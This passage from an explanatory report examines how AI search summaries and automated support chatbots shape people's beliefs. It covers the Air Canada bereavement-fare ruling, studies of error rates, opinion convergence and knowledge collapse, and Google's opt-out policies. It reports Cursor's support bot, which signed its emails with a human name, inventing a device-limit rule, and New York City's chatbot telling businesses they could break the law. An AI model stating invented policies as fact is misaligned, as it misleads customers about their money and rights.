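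The market as a whole seems to have benefited. Contributors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't, and they covered small companies that analysts had neglected. Without AI-assisted articles, investors looking up those companies would often have found nothing. The share of companies with any coverage rose from roughly 40% to 47% during the peak. Shares became 5% to 6% more liquid, meaning easier to trade without moving the price, and prices reflected news sooner.

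## What do automated support replies lead people to believe?

Automated support replies have led customers to believe in refund rights and login rules that didn't exist. A few such cases are well documented, but there is little evidence on how common they are. The most useful figure, an error rate of 17.4%, comes from a single company.

Customers have good reason to believe an airline's automated reply about refunds because the airline makes the refund rules, and they often have nobody else to ask. A reader who doubts Google's overview about ibuprofen, by contrast, can check the websites it summarises. A wrong support reply can also mislead customers about their own money, rights or deadlines. Someone who wrongly thinks they can claim a refund after a trip may buy a ticket they can't afford.

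### How a support reply is made

Suppose the person with the sore knee asks an online pharmacy whether they can return an unopened box of ibuprofen. As with a search summary, software typically retrieves relevant text and a language model writes an answer from it. But the text comes from the pharmacy's own stored returns policy and help pages, and the software may also look up the customer's order. If the system isn't meant to answer the question, it should pass the conversation to a member of staff.

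A false rule can enter at any of these steps. The stored policy may be out of date, or the software may retrieve the rule for cosmetics instead of medicines. If no document covers the question, the model may write that the customer has 30 days because many shops allow that. The hand-over is supposed to catch such cases, but it works only if the software detects that it has no answer, which is hard because an invented rule looks just like a real one.

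The software can also apply the right rule to the wrong purchase. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that must identify which order the customer means before answering a refund question. In a conversation from Saudi Arabia on 1 August 2026, a customer said the system had the wrong order. The written reply acknowledged this, but the confirmation card below it still showed the old order. The customer confirmed the card, and the system later transferred them to a human agent without having checked the order they meant. Until then, the customer could easily have believed the company was looking into the right order.

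### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the reply, which said that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date.

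In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after travel. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with this rule. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

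Moffatt applied for the reduced rate on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the next few months. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon but no refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

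Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule on the linked page. It relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets. It also said it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this cost them money. Rivers found all five. He called Air Canada's argument that it wasn't responsible for its chatbot "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.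 Its defence based on the tariff also failed, because it hadn't supplied the relevant part.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give damages of $670.88. Two addition errors of $10 each seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

The experiments on search summaries measured attitudes or intentions a few minutes after reading. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal accepted that one person had read a false statement, believed it, and lost money by acting on it. This happened even though the correct rule was one click away. The case is weaker evidence about language models, because Air Canada never said what kind of chatbot it used, and an employee may have written the false sentence years earlier.

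### Cursor's invented login rule

In another well-known case, a language model probably did invent the rule. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. One asked customer support why, and "Sam" replied by email that Cursor allowed one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

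Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a piece of software. A bug that affected slow connections appears to have caused the logouts. The invented rule was easy to believe because it explained the logouts users were already experiencing.

*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes reports of users cancelling their subscriptions as the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised on both sites. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Truell as saying that the company had refunded the user who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails. The company still seems willing to automate support. Truell said in Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025) that, by December 2025, it had automated about 80% of its own employees'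 support tickets.

This false belief didn't last long, because Cursor's customers discuss their experiences in public and the company was reading what they wrote. If a gas supplier's software invented a rule about meter readings, each customer might accept it without discussing it with others and never find out it was false.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules. When reporters tested it in 2024, its answers would have led businesses to break the law. It said employers could take a cut of employees' tips, businesses could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. It also got the minimum wage wrong. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, add that it told owners they could fire employees who report harassment.

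The mayor at the time, Eric Adams, kept the chatbot running and said it needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. This conflicted with the chatbot's purpose, which was to help owners look up their legal obligations, and left them to check every answer themselves. The city also corrected some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would take.

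Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after reporters first documented its false answers. Those reporters wrote their own test questions, so their findings don't show how many business owners received a false answer or acted on one.

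### How often replies are wrong

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary support conversations. The researchers had people label 1,000 real replies from one unnamed company's chatbots as right or wrong. They also recorded how many of the company's policies (rules about what the chatbot may say or do) applied to each question.

| Policies that applied | Replies | Wrong | Error rate |
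|---|---|---|---|
| None clearly | 183 | 4 | 2.2% |
| One | 341 | 32 | 9.4% |
| Several | 476 | 138 | 29.0% |
| All replies | 1,000 | 174 | 17.4% |

In simulated tests by Liu, Hu and colleagues, nine models mishandled 33.1% of questions that involved several policies, usually by following one rule and breaking another. For example, a woman's request for a refund on her husband's flight involves the refund rules, the identity checks and possibly a rule that staff must handle such cases. Questions like this made up just under half of the sample but 79% of the errors. These errors are bad for customers because people with complicated problems probably most need a correct answer.

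The 17.4% counts wrong replies, and a reply can be wrong because it withholds something the customer was entitled to know or skips an identity check. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often customers came to believe something false. It also comes from one company, and the researchers use it only to show why their tests are needed.

They also put 30 difficult questions to each of three American city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. An AI judge marked 44 of the 90 replies wrong. The questions deliberately combined several policies, so the result is weak evidence of how often residents usually get wrong answers. The judge probably undercounted the errors, because in a separate check against human markers it missed 30% of the errors and wrongly flagged only 5% of the correct replies.

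Simple lookups are easier, but not always reliable. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) reports a test of an assistant for insurance agents, run by the assistant's own developers. The assistant answered 1,118 of 1,200 questions correctly (93.2%). It was right 99.3% of the time about a customer's billing plan, but only 80.7% of the time when it had to find a policy number.

Government chatbots reach far more people. Liu, Zhong and colleagues report that chatbots at three US agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), have handled over 70 million interactions. The IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the agency's tax collection chat services in *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026). TIGTA found 29 automated responses that gave too little information and 44 keywords or questions that the chatbot handled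 badly or didn't recognise, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*. In its recommendations, TIGTA (2026) also notes that some links were broken and that people using the Spanish version couldn't type in a question.

Most of these faults are failures to answer, which leave taxpayers without information but don't necessarily mislead them. The figures are counts of software faults, not of conversations that went wrong. MeriTalk reports that the IRS couldn't say how often conversations went wrong, because it had no performance measures for these services and its data contained significant inaccuracies. TIGTA still judged the service good overall, according to FedScoop.

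Tests of general-purpose AI models are larger but less direct. Liu, Zhong and colleagues gave ten models with web search 4,097 multiple-choice questions about public services in Canada, the US and Australia. The best model answered 78.3% correctly, and average accuracy fell from 65.6% on national questions to 56.7% on local ones. Today's agency chatbots may do better, because they can draw on a small set of official documents and newer models have come out since the test. The drop on local questions still suggests that town councils should be more cautious than national agencies. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), models repeatedly failed to signal gaps in their knowledge when the Open Data Institute tested them on tens of thousands of public-service questions.

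### Do customers know, and would it help?

It is unclear how many customers realise that software is answering them, and the evidence is anecdotal. Both sides in the Air Canada case accepted that Moffatt hadn't been chatting with an employee. Cursor's users, by contrast, got an email signed with a human name. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, a California law will stop businesses from passing off customer service chatbots as human and will let customers of large companies demand a person.

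*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment on disclosure, though it wasn't about customer service. In the experiment, chatbots changed people's views less when the researchers disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade. Whichever disclosure people saw, the chatbots made about two factual claims per message, and roughly 95% to 96% of these were accurate. Fewer or less accurate facts are therefore unlikely to explain the difference in persuasion.

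In the policy-message experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labelling a text as AI-written did not change how persuasive it was. People may discount a message more when they learn its purpose than when they learn that an AI wrote it. If so, the notice "this assistant is designed to reduce refunds" would make customers warier than "this is an AI assistant". None of these studies tested this on real customers. It isn't clear that either notice would have helped Moffatt, who had no reason to suspect a reply that promised a refund.

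Customers react badly to errors they can see. Nordqvist (2026), in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*, describes a European study in which people shown incorrect advice from a shopping assistant felt much more strongly that the service had failed them. The results suggest that whether they keep using the assistant may depend more on their loss of trust than on the error itself. But a customer told a false refund rule usually can't see the error until the company refuses to pay.

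### Human staff make mistakes too

The alternative to an automated reply is often a long wait for an employee who may also be wrong. Auditors for TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines. Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service* reports that the caller did not get quality service in 52 of them (26%). Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be between 20% and 32%. TIGTA staff also made 91 unannounced visits to IRS help centres and didn't get full assistance on 30 of them, according to Bramwell's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* (2026).

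The 26% and the chatbots' 17.4% are not comparable enough to conclude that software is more accurate. "Quality service" covers courtesy and promptness as well as correct answers, and the callers had tax problems while the chatbot's users were customers of a private company. A fair comparison would give the same questions to people and software. The closest is the test by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, in which five people with a search engine and unlimited time, which few call-centre employees have, averaged 92.7% on a sample of the questions, about 15 points above the best model.

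Staff and software may do better together. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

A system that picks from prewritten answers is more consistent than human employees, so one wrong answer goes to everyone who asks, whereas a mistaken employee misleads only the people they answer. The company can also correct a prewritten answer for everyone at once. Systems that write each reply afresh lose some of this advantage, and the Open Data Institute found the models' answers inconsistent.

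The strongest argument for automation is speed. The US Social Security Administration added a phone chatbot that covers 74 common questions, and automation went from handling about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year to almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). That is about 35 million calls in the year, or half of the 68 million callers the agency served. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) reports that the average time to answer fell from 27.9 minutes to 15.9.

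The 15.9-minute average understates the wait, because the agency counts anyone who accepts a callback as having waited zero minutes. In September 2025, when the official average was 7 minutes, people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes and people who chose a callback waited about an hour. Some of the improvement also came from reassigning staff rather than from automation. The average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in July, when the agency began moving about 1,000 local office employees onto the phones each day.

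Still, about 25 million calls that year ended without any service, and the automated line is generally open day and night. For a routine question, such as how to replace a Medicare card, an immediate answer is better than a busy signal.

The accuracy of the answers is much harder to establish. Of the callers who answered the agency's survey, 87% said the agency had resolved their problem on first contact, but the survey goes only to people who spoke to an employee. The agency says it reviews transcripts of automated calls and collects comments through its website. The audit gives no error rate for the 35 million calls that automation handled.

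## Are people's views becoming more alike?

There is little evidence so far that search summaries are making people's beliefs more alike. In the most direct experiment, which used chatbots rather than search summaries, people's opinions did not become less varied. Worries about sameness usually rest on evidence that AI answers resemble one another or that people draw on fewer sources, not on measurements of what people believe.

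Neither of these implies that people's beliefs become more alike. Everyone who asks about daily ibuprofen could get the same overview and still disagree if half of them distrust it. People could also read a wide range of websites and all conclude that the drug is harmless if the websites copied one another.

### Variety in the answers

Aral and colleagues found that overviews had less "response variety" than ordinary search results in every category of query. To measure this, they treated each sentence or bullet point of an overview as one item, and each extract on the ordinary results page as one item. Software turned every item into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that items with similar meanings got similar numbers. The score for a page is the average distance between its items:

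variety = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of items

A low score partly reflects the purpose of a summary. An overview is one piece of prose about one question, whereas the extracts come from different writers. An irrelevant extract also raises the score as much as an informative one.

The measure also compares items within a page, not the pages that different people see. If Google showed everyone in a country the same ten links, each page could still score high for variety.

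Grossman and colleagues came closer to comparing what different people see. They ran each of 100 queries twice at the same moment, then divided the number of sources that appeared in both runs by the total number of distinct sources. If each run has ten sources and they share eight, the score is 8/12, or 0.67.

| Difference between the two runs | AI overviews | Ordinary results | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
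| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Location | 0.64 | 0.76 | Not tested |
| Device | 0.55 | 0.69 | Not tested |

Two people who type the same question will therefore tend to share fewer sources in their overviews than in their ordinary links. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", also changed the sources in overviews more than those in ordinary results. On a related score that gives extra weight to the top sources, the overlap between results for the original and edited queries was 0.49 for overviews and 0.74 for ordinary results.

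Two overviews can cite different hospitals and still give the same advice, although overviews with more similar sources also tended to have more similar wording (a correlation of 0.62). A shared message would matter most on disputed questions. When Grossman and colleagues asked debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming, 33.4% of the overviews opened by taking a side, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers.

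### Variety in the sources

Aral and colleagues also found that overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most visited websites, and less often to the rest. Xu and colleagues' results for trending searches seem to contradict this. The ten websites that overviews cited most received 29.7% of all citations, while the ten most common websites in the ordinary results received 54.5% of first-page links.

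Both findings can be true, because a site's popularity is different from how often it recurs in search results. Suppose that 100 links of each kind were divided like this:

| Links to | Overviews | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| Ten giant websites | 30 | 55 |
| Other websites in the top 1,000 | 45 | 10 |
| Less visited websites | 25 | 35 |

In this invented example, overviews include more links to the top 1,000 websites (75 compared with 65), but a much smaller share of their links go to the top ten. The real samples also differed. About half of the trending searches were about sport, and half of the ordinary links that Xu and colleagues counted led to social platforms, which raises the top ten's share.

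It is unclear whether AI overviews favour well-known websites more than ordinary search does. Aral and colleagues found that they do, but Grossman and colleagues found the opposite. In the Grossman study, the top 1,000 websites supplied 37.8% of ordinary results and 36.5% of overview sources. When only the top-ranked source for each query was counted, the shares were 52.7% and 40.0%. The two teams used different queries and popularity rankings. The figures from Aral and colleagues are also not entirely consistent. Of the domains in overviews, 23.3% were missing from their list of the million most popular, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results, which suggests that overviews use slightly more obscure sources.

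The pages that overviews cite are also a poor guide to what people read, since few readers open them. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found in American browsing records from 2019 to 2024 that people visited more distinct websites after they began using chatbots, and that the increase lasted. In its separate sample of 226 Chrome users, visits after a chatbot query were spread over more websites than visits after a search.

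These people chose to use chatbots, and some may have started just as they began a project that needed a lot of browsing. The breadth also came from browsing sessions that used both a chatbot and a search engine, which covered about 21 websites on average, compared with 17 for search alone and 6 for a chatbot alone.

Overviews reduce the number of pages people open, but a group can read more widely even if each person opens fewer pages. For example, a thousand people who each open a different page read more pages between them than a thousand who all open the same five.

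### What a common answer would do

A simple model shows how much a shared answer could narrow opinion. Let x be a reader's position on some scale, a the position of the answer, and w the fraction of the distance that the reader moves toward it. Then the reader's new position is

x′ = (1 − w)x + wa

Because a is the same for everyone, the difference between any two readers' views is multiplied by 1 − w. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore multiplied by (1 − w)². If w = 0.1, meaning that a single answer moves everyone a tenth of the way toward it, the variance falls by 19%.

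The experiment on one-sided summaries by Xu, Dash and colleagues gives a rough idea of w. The control group's average attitude was 3.43 on a scale from 1 to 6, and a harm summary lowered it by 0.40. If the summary stood for the lowest possible position, then

w = 0.40 / (3.43 − 1) ≈ 0.16

The shift produced by the deliberately one-sided summaries would cut the variance in people's views by about 30% if everyone saw the same summary and moved the same fraction of the way toward its position. Real overviews probably have a smaller effect. People with firm views also tend to move less, and they are often furthest from the average.

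Other influences, such as family, work and news, push people's views apart again. If w = 0.1, these influences would have to add back 19% of the original variance before the next answer to keep the spread constant. Whether they do has to be measured and can't be derived from the model.

### When the answer follows the question

In the model, everyone gets the same answer, but in practice overviews depend partly on how people word their searches. Suppose half the population is sceptical about something and averages −1 on a scale from −5 to +5, while the other half averages +1. If the variance within each group is 1, the variance of the whole population is 1 + 1² = 2.

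A common answer at 0, with w = 0.1, would reduce this to 1.62. But suppose the sceptics' wording brings up an answer at −3 and the believers' wording brings up one at +3. The group averages then move to −1.2 and +1.2, and the total variance becomes

0.81 + 1.2² = 2.25

People's views have become more alike within each group but more divided across the population. The gap between the groups widens whenever the two answers are further apart than the groups' views already were.

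An early experiment found signs of this. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, a 2024 study by Sharma, Liao and Xiao described by Aral and colleagues, people using AI search asked for and read a narrower set of views than people using conventional search. When the AI expressed an opinion, it tended to reinforce what the person already thought.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups held different beliefs on all six topics tested, with effect sizes from 0.29 to 1.39. Beliefs did not differ when the researchers showed both groups the same results and only told each group that the results came from a different search, so the effect came from the results people saw and not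 from the wording alone.

The researchers repeated the experiment with answers from ChatGPT. The two wordings left people about as far apart as they had with Google on gas prices (d = 0.53 with ChatGPT and 0.54 with Google), further apart on crime rates (0.53 and 0.29), and much closer together on nuclear energy (0.50 and 1.39). These gaps appeared even though ChatGPT's answers acknowledged the opposing view. So AI answers can preserve disagreement, but they don't consistently do so more than links.

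These gaps overstate what happens in ordinary life, because the researchers gave everyone a slanted query. When people wrote their own queries, the share that were slanted ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the coronavirus. The slant correlated only weakly with people's existing beliefs (0.13 to 0.24). Most people would have asked a fairly neutral question, so the widening effect is probably modest on most topics. Leung and Urminsky also weakened this effect by changing the software to return broader results, which made people more likely to update their beliefs.

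### Tests on beliefs

The most direct evidence on convergence comes from Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*. They asked 4,088 Americans to rate policy proposals from 0 to 10, on subjects such as tax reform and emissions targets. About three quarters then discussed the proposals with one of six chatbots, while the rest chatted about travel. Everyone rated the proposals again afterward.

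The experiment provides no evidence that chatbots bring people's views closer together. If they did, the standard deviation of the ratings should have fallen, but it rose by about 0.1 points. Chance could explain the difference from the travel group, so the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots drive people apart. The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed.

Hewitt and colleagues chose these proposals because earlier groups of citizens had debated them in deliberative polls, where a random sample of people read balanced material and discuss it in small groups. In those polls, the spread fell by 0.13 points and the party gap by 0.31. The chatbots shifted average opinion in broadly the same directions as the polls, but did not make people's views more alike. This can happen because if everyone's rating rises by one point, the average rises too, but people disagree as much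 as before.

A chatbot can respond to what each person says, so the effect of a ten-minute conversation may differ from that of reading the same summary as everyone else. The effect also depends on what the chatbot's operator wants. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which one version of GPT-4o encouraged people toward the political centre and another confirmed their existing views. The centrist version reduced polarisation, and a weaker effect remained a month later, though only some participants were affected.

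Simulations can produce much stronger convergence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), simulated people started in two camps, with beliefs drawn from Reddit arguments. They repeatedly exchanged views with a language model that had access to all their beliefs, and after 200 rounds their beliefs were concentrated in one narrow range. This feedback between people and models is worth taking seriously because real models are trained on what people write. But the simulated people had few of the outside influences that real people have.

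### Shared wording

People's writing may become more alike even if their views don't. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who had learned from AI summaries wrote more similar advice than people who had used web links. The summary group had just read similar material, so this doesn't show a lasting change in how they wrote or what they believed.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, less active users of one online platform began posting longer comments in more predictable language, which suggests that a language model was helping them. Yet the opinions in their comments became more polarised, with liberal users posting more liberal comments and conservative users more conservative ones. More active users showed little of this shift, and their comments became less hostile.

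The positions these users expressed were moving apart, even though a count of AI-sounding phrases would have suggested that they were converging. But their comments may not reflect their beliefs, because someone who asks a chatbot to strengthen an argument may post a more extreme version of it without changing their own mind.

### When agreement is a gain

If an overview correctly explains the risks of daily ibuprofen, it is good for everyone to believe it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) accepts that similar AI outputs aren't a problem in themselves, but warns that AI systems are becoming much easier to consult than alternatives such as libraries, which gives a few companies a lot of power over what people learn. Leung and Urminsky argue that a divided society needs a shared understanding of the facts.

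The experiment on detail and tone by Wu and colleagues, in which accurate AI answers raised the share of correct judgements about factual claims from 63.3% to 80.0%, allows a rough estimate of this gain. If all the claims were equally hard, the chance that two randomly chosen people gave the same verdict on a claim rose from

0.633² + 0.367² ≈ 54%

to

0.80² + 0.20² = 68%

Wu and colleagues also report that beliefs about these claims became more "polarized", with more answers near 0% or 100%. Polarization in this sense is compatible with growing agreement. Because the AI supported some claims and rejected others, people could become surer that one claim was true and another was false while agreeing more with each other about both.

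The argument is weaker for questions of value. Participants' agreement with the AI rose by 15.2 percentage points on opinions, almost as much as the 16.7 points on facts, but a change of opinion can't be measured as a gain in accuracy. Shared answers also make shared mistakes harder to notice. If everyone at a dinner table has read the same wrong overview about ibuprofen, nobody there has a different answer to compare it with.

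### Knowledge collapse

Even accurate answers could narrow what a society knows if they repeatedly leave out the same things. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models this possibility by treating knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI sample from the middle, or learn nothing. The first two options are like reading a book and reading a two-paragraph summary of it.

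Public knowledge is an estimate built from the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so a neglected rare idea is valuable to whoever finds it. But they can judge each option's value only from past rounds. Every ten rounds, a new generation assumes existing public knowledge is the full range of what there is to know.

Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. After nine generations it was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. (The paper describes the last result as 3.2 times as far from the truth as the first, but these distances imply about 4.4 times.)

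The result depends heavily on the assumptions. By default, the AI omits everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which in a bell curve is nearly half of all knowledge. When Peterson moved the cut-off to two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Faster learning about the value of rare ideas also offset much of the price difference. Without new generations, the tails shrank once and then stayed stable.

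As an example of what language models leave out, Peterson describes a test in which two small models repeatedly made lists of 20 languages. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Both models are now very old, and a search summary can draw on web pages about things its model would rarely mention.

The later steps could happen through human writers too. Druck and Smith point out that someone writing about the best film ever made might ask ChatGPT for candidates and then write the article themselves. The article would repeat the model's choices, but an AI detector wouldn't flag it. Writers who rely on Google's top links have a similar effect without AI, though AI makes such articles cheaper to produce.

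*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a related model based on effort. When people work out a problem themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case, for instance, learns about the patient and may also teach colleagues something. AI advice gives people less reason to make that effort. But as *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) emphasises, knowledge collapse in this model is conditional. It is unlikely if curiosity or professional duty keeps people working things out anyway.

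Peterson's model would be less convincing as an account of search if overviews covered unusual ideas just as well as the pages people would otherwise read. The conflicting findings on obscure websites don't settle whether they do, because an overview can cite an obscure page and use only its most ordinary sentence. The model would also be less convincing if people noticed what summaries left out and looked for it, or if the range of ideas in new writing held steady over several years of heavy AI use.

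### A web without visitors

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, describes another way knowledge could be lost, even if AI answers are broad and accurate. Visits to a website help pay for its content and help search engines identify good sources. An AI platform that answers questions itself diverts some of those visits. In Chan's model, the platform gives too little weight to the cost of producing future content, so it sends too few visitors to the websites it depends on.

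Costly information can then become what Chan calls "subcritical". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each careful product test earns enough to pay for 1.5 more. If its income falls by 40%, each test pays for only 0.9 of another, and after ten rounds the number of new tests has fallen to

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

of what it was. The loss can feed on itself, because fewer visits also mean less evidence about which sources are good. Ordinary search gets worse, and more people turn to AI. Chan finds that this can happen even when the content is truthful, the AI is accurate and its users are rational. The proposed remedies include royalties to replace the lost visitors.

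Good evidence supports the first step, since overviews reduce clicks. *Answering Without Referring* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) also finds that wider access to AI search cut the use of search by 9.4%, and that informational categories lost the most referred visitors. Evidence for the later steps is mostly anecdotal. Xu and colleagues cite a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic, but one closure doesn't show that fewer people are writing good travel advice.

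The model also fits some sites better than others. A hospital's page on ibuprofen may not depend on advertising, so it could survive with few visitors. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles without advertising income, but some of them start out as readers, so fewer visits could lead to fewer volunteers. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia's English articles by about 15%.

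Researchers could test the model by comparing topics where overviews are common with similar topics where they are rare. If publishers kept producing as much original, expensive material on both, and search engines stayed as good at identifying reliable pages, Chan's mechanism would not be operating. If publishers produced less of this material only on topics where overviews had reduced visits to their sites, the range of available views could shrink even while readers' beliefs remained as varied as before.

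## Did readers have a choice, and does it matter if they did not?

People can avoid most search summaries, but on Google this takes a workaround, and few people move to a search engine that lets them turn summaries off. Showing readers summaries they never agreed to see does not by itself mean that Google wrongs them. The case against summaries is strongest when people can't realistically leave, as in some schools, or don't realise that they are reading AI text.

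### What people can switch off

Google treats overviews as a core part of search, like its boxes of facts about famous people, and says on its help page that such features "cannot be turned off". People can use the Web filter to see only text links, but they must select it after each search.

*You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search* (Corbett, 2026) describes two shortcuts for avoiding it. The first is to add "-ai" to the end of a query. The hyphen makes Google filter out the word after it, so this works badly for searches about AI. People also have to remember to add it to every search, which would be about 77 times a month for the average member of the American browsing panel. The second is to paste a line of code into Chrome's settings so that searches from the address bar open with the Web filter on. This lasts, but Corbett stopped seeing top news stories and Wikipedia summaries and could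 no longer use the search bar as a calculator.

McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training* that Google's newest setting will soon let people keep their search history without letting Google train AI on their future searches. They will still see AI answers when they use it. Website owners are getting more control than readers, because Google has begun offering them an opt-out from its AI search features, according to Southern (2026) in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*.

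Other search engines make AI answers easier to turn off. DuckDuckGo lets people set its AI answers to "Never" and runs a separate address where all AI features are off. In June 2026, Microsoft released a browser extension that turns Bing's AI answers on or off with one click. Installing it also makes Bing the browser's default search engine, according to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Lets Bing Users Turn Off Copilot AI Answers* (2026). Bing's own menu once had a similar setting, but Microsoft removed it, so people can't count on keeping a control they have now.

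Switching search engines is free, but few people do it. In December 2025, Google had 90.82% of the search market, Bing 4.03% and DuckDuckGo 0.78%, according to Windows Central's *Is Bing search minus AI better than Google?*.

People have even less control over AI text outside search results. A customer can ask a company's chatbot for a human agent, but in most places the company decides whether to provide one, and the wait may be long. California's new right to demand a person will apply only to large companies. DuckDuckGo promises to filter out AI-generated content only "as best we can", and detectors make too many mistakes for any filter to catch every machine-written page. No setting can block AI answers that friends or relatives repeat in conversation.

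### All or nothing in schools

Students have the least choice. In August 2026, Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many American schoolchildren who use its classroom software. After an outcry, it announced on 3 November that Gemini would be off until school administrators turned it on. But Google Search would be off too, and schools that refused the AI tools would lose it, according to ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026).

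Tangermann (2026) reports in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* that Google described this as "more choice, not less", and said its AI features in schools would guide students through problems instead of giving quick answers. Parents face a similar choice at home. When Common Sense Media criticised the AI answers children get, a Google spokesman told Education Week (2026) that parents "have controls to turn Search off".

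Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google until 2022, suggests that the company won't give schools an off switch for AI Overviews because the switch could be evidence that AI Overviews is a separate product from Search. Publishers had made that argument in lawsuits against Google, which a judge dismissed. Antitrust experts who spoke to NPR for *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) neither fully accepted Pizzo's theory nor ruled it out, and Google didn't respond to questions about it.

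*As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026) reports that some school districts are considering dropping Google's products altogether. The Los Angeles district, which has half a million students, blocked the AI features. A campaigner told the Associated Press that the district made no formal announcement and that the move surprised parents and students. So the students had no say in losing the AI answers either.

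### What people seem to prefer

In an August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 20% of American adults who had seen AI search summaries found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not useful at all. Of the same group, 46% had little or no trust in them. Since 72% found summaries at least somewhat useful, at least 18% must have found them useful without much trusting them (72 + 46 − 100). Pew didn't ask whether people wanted an off switch, and those who find summaries useful may still want to choose when to see them.

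Google justifies not offering a switch to turn off AI overviews partly with evidence from volunteers. It first tested overviews extensively in Search Labs, a programme people join to try experimental features, according to the company's answers reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*. People who sign up to try AI features probably like them more than most people do.

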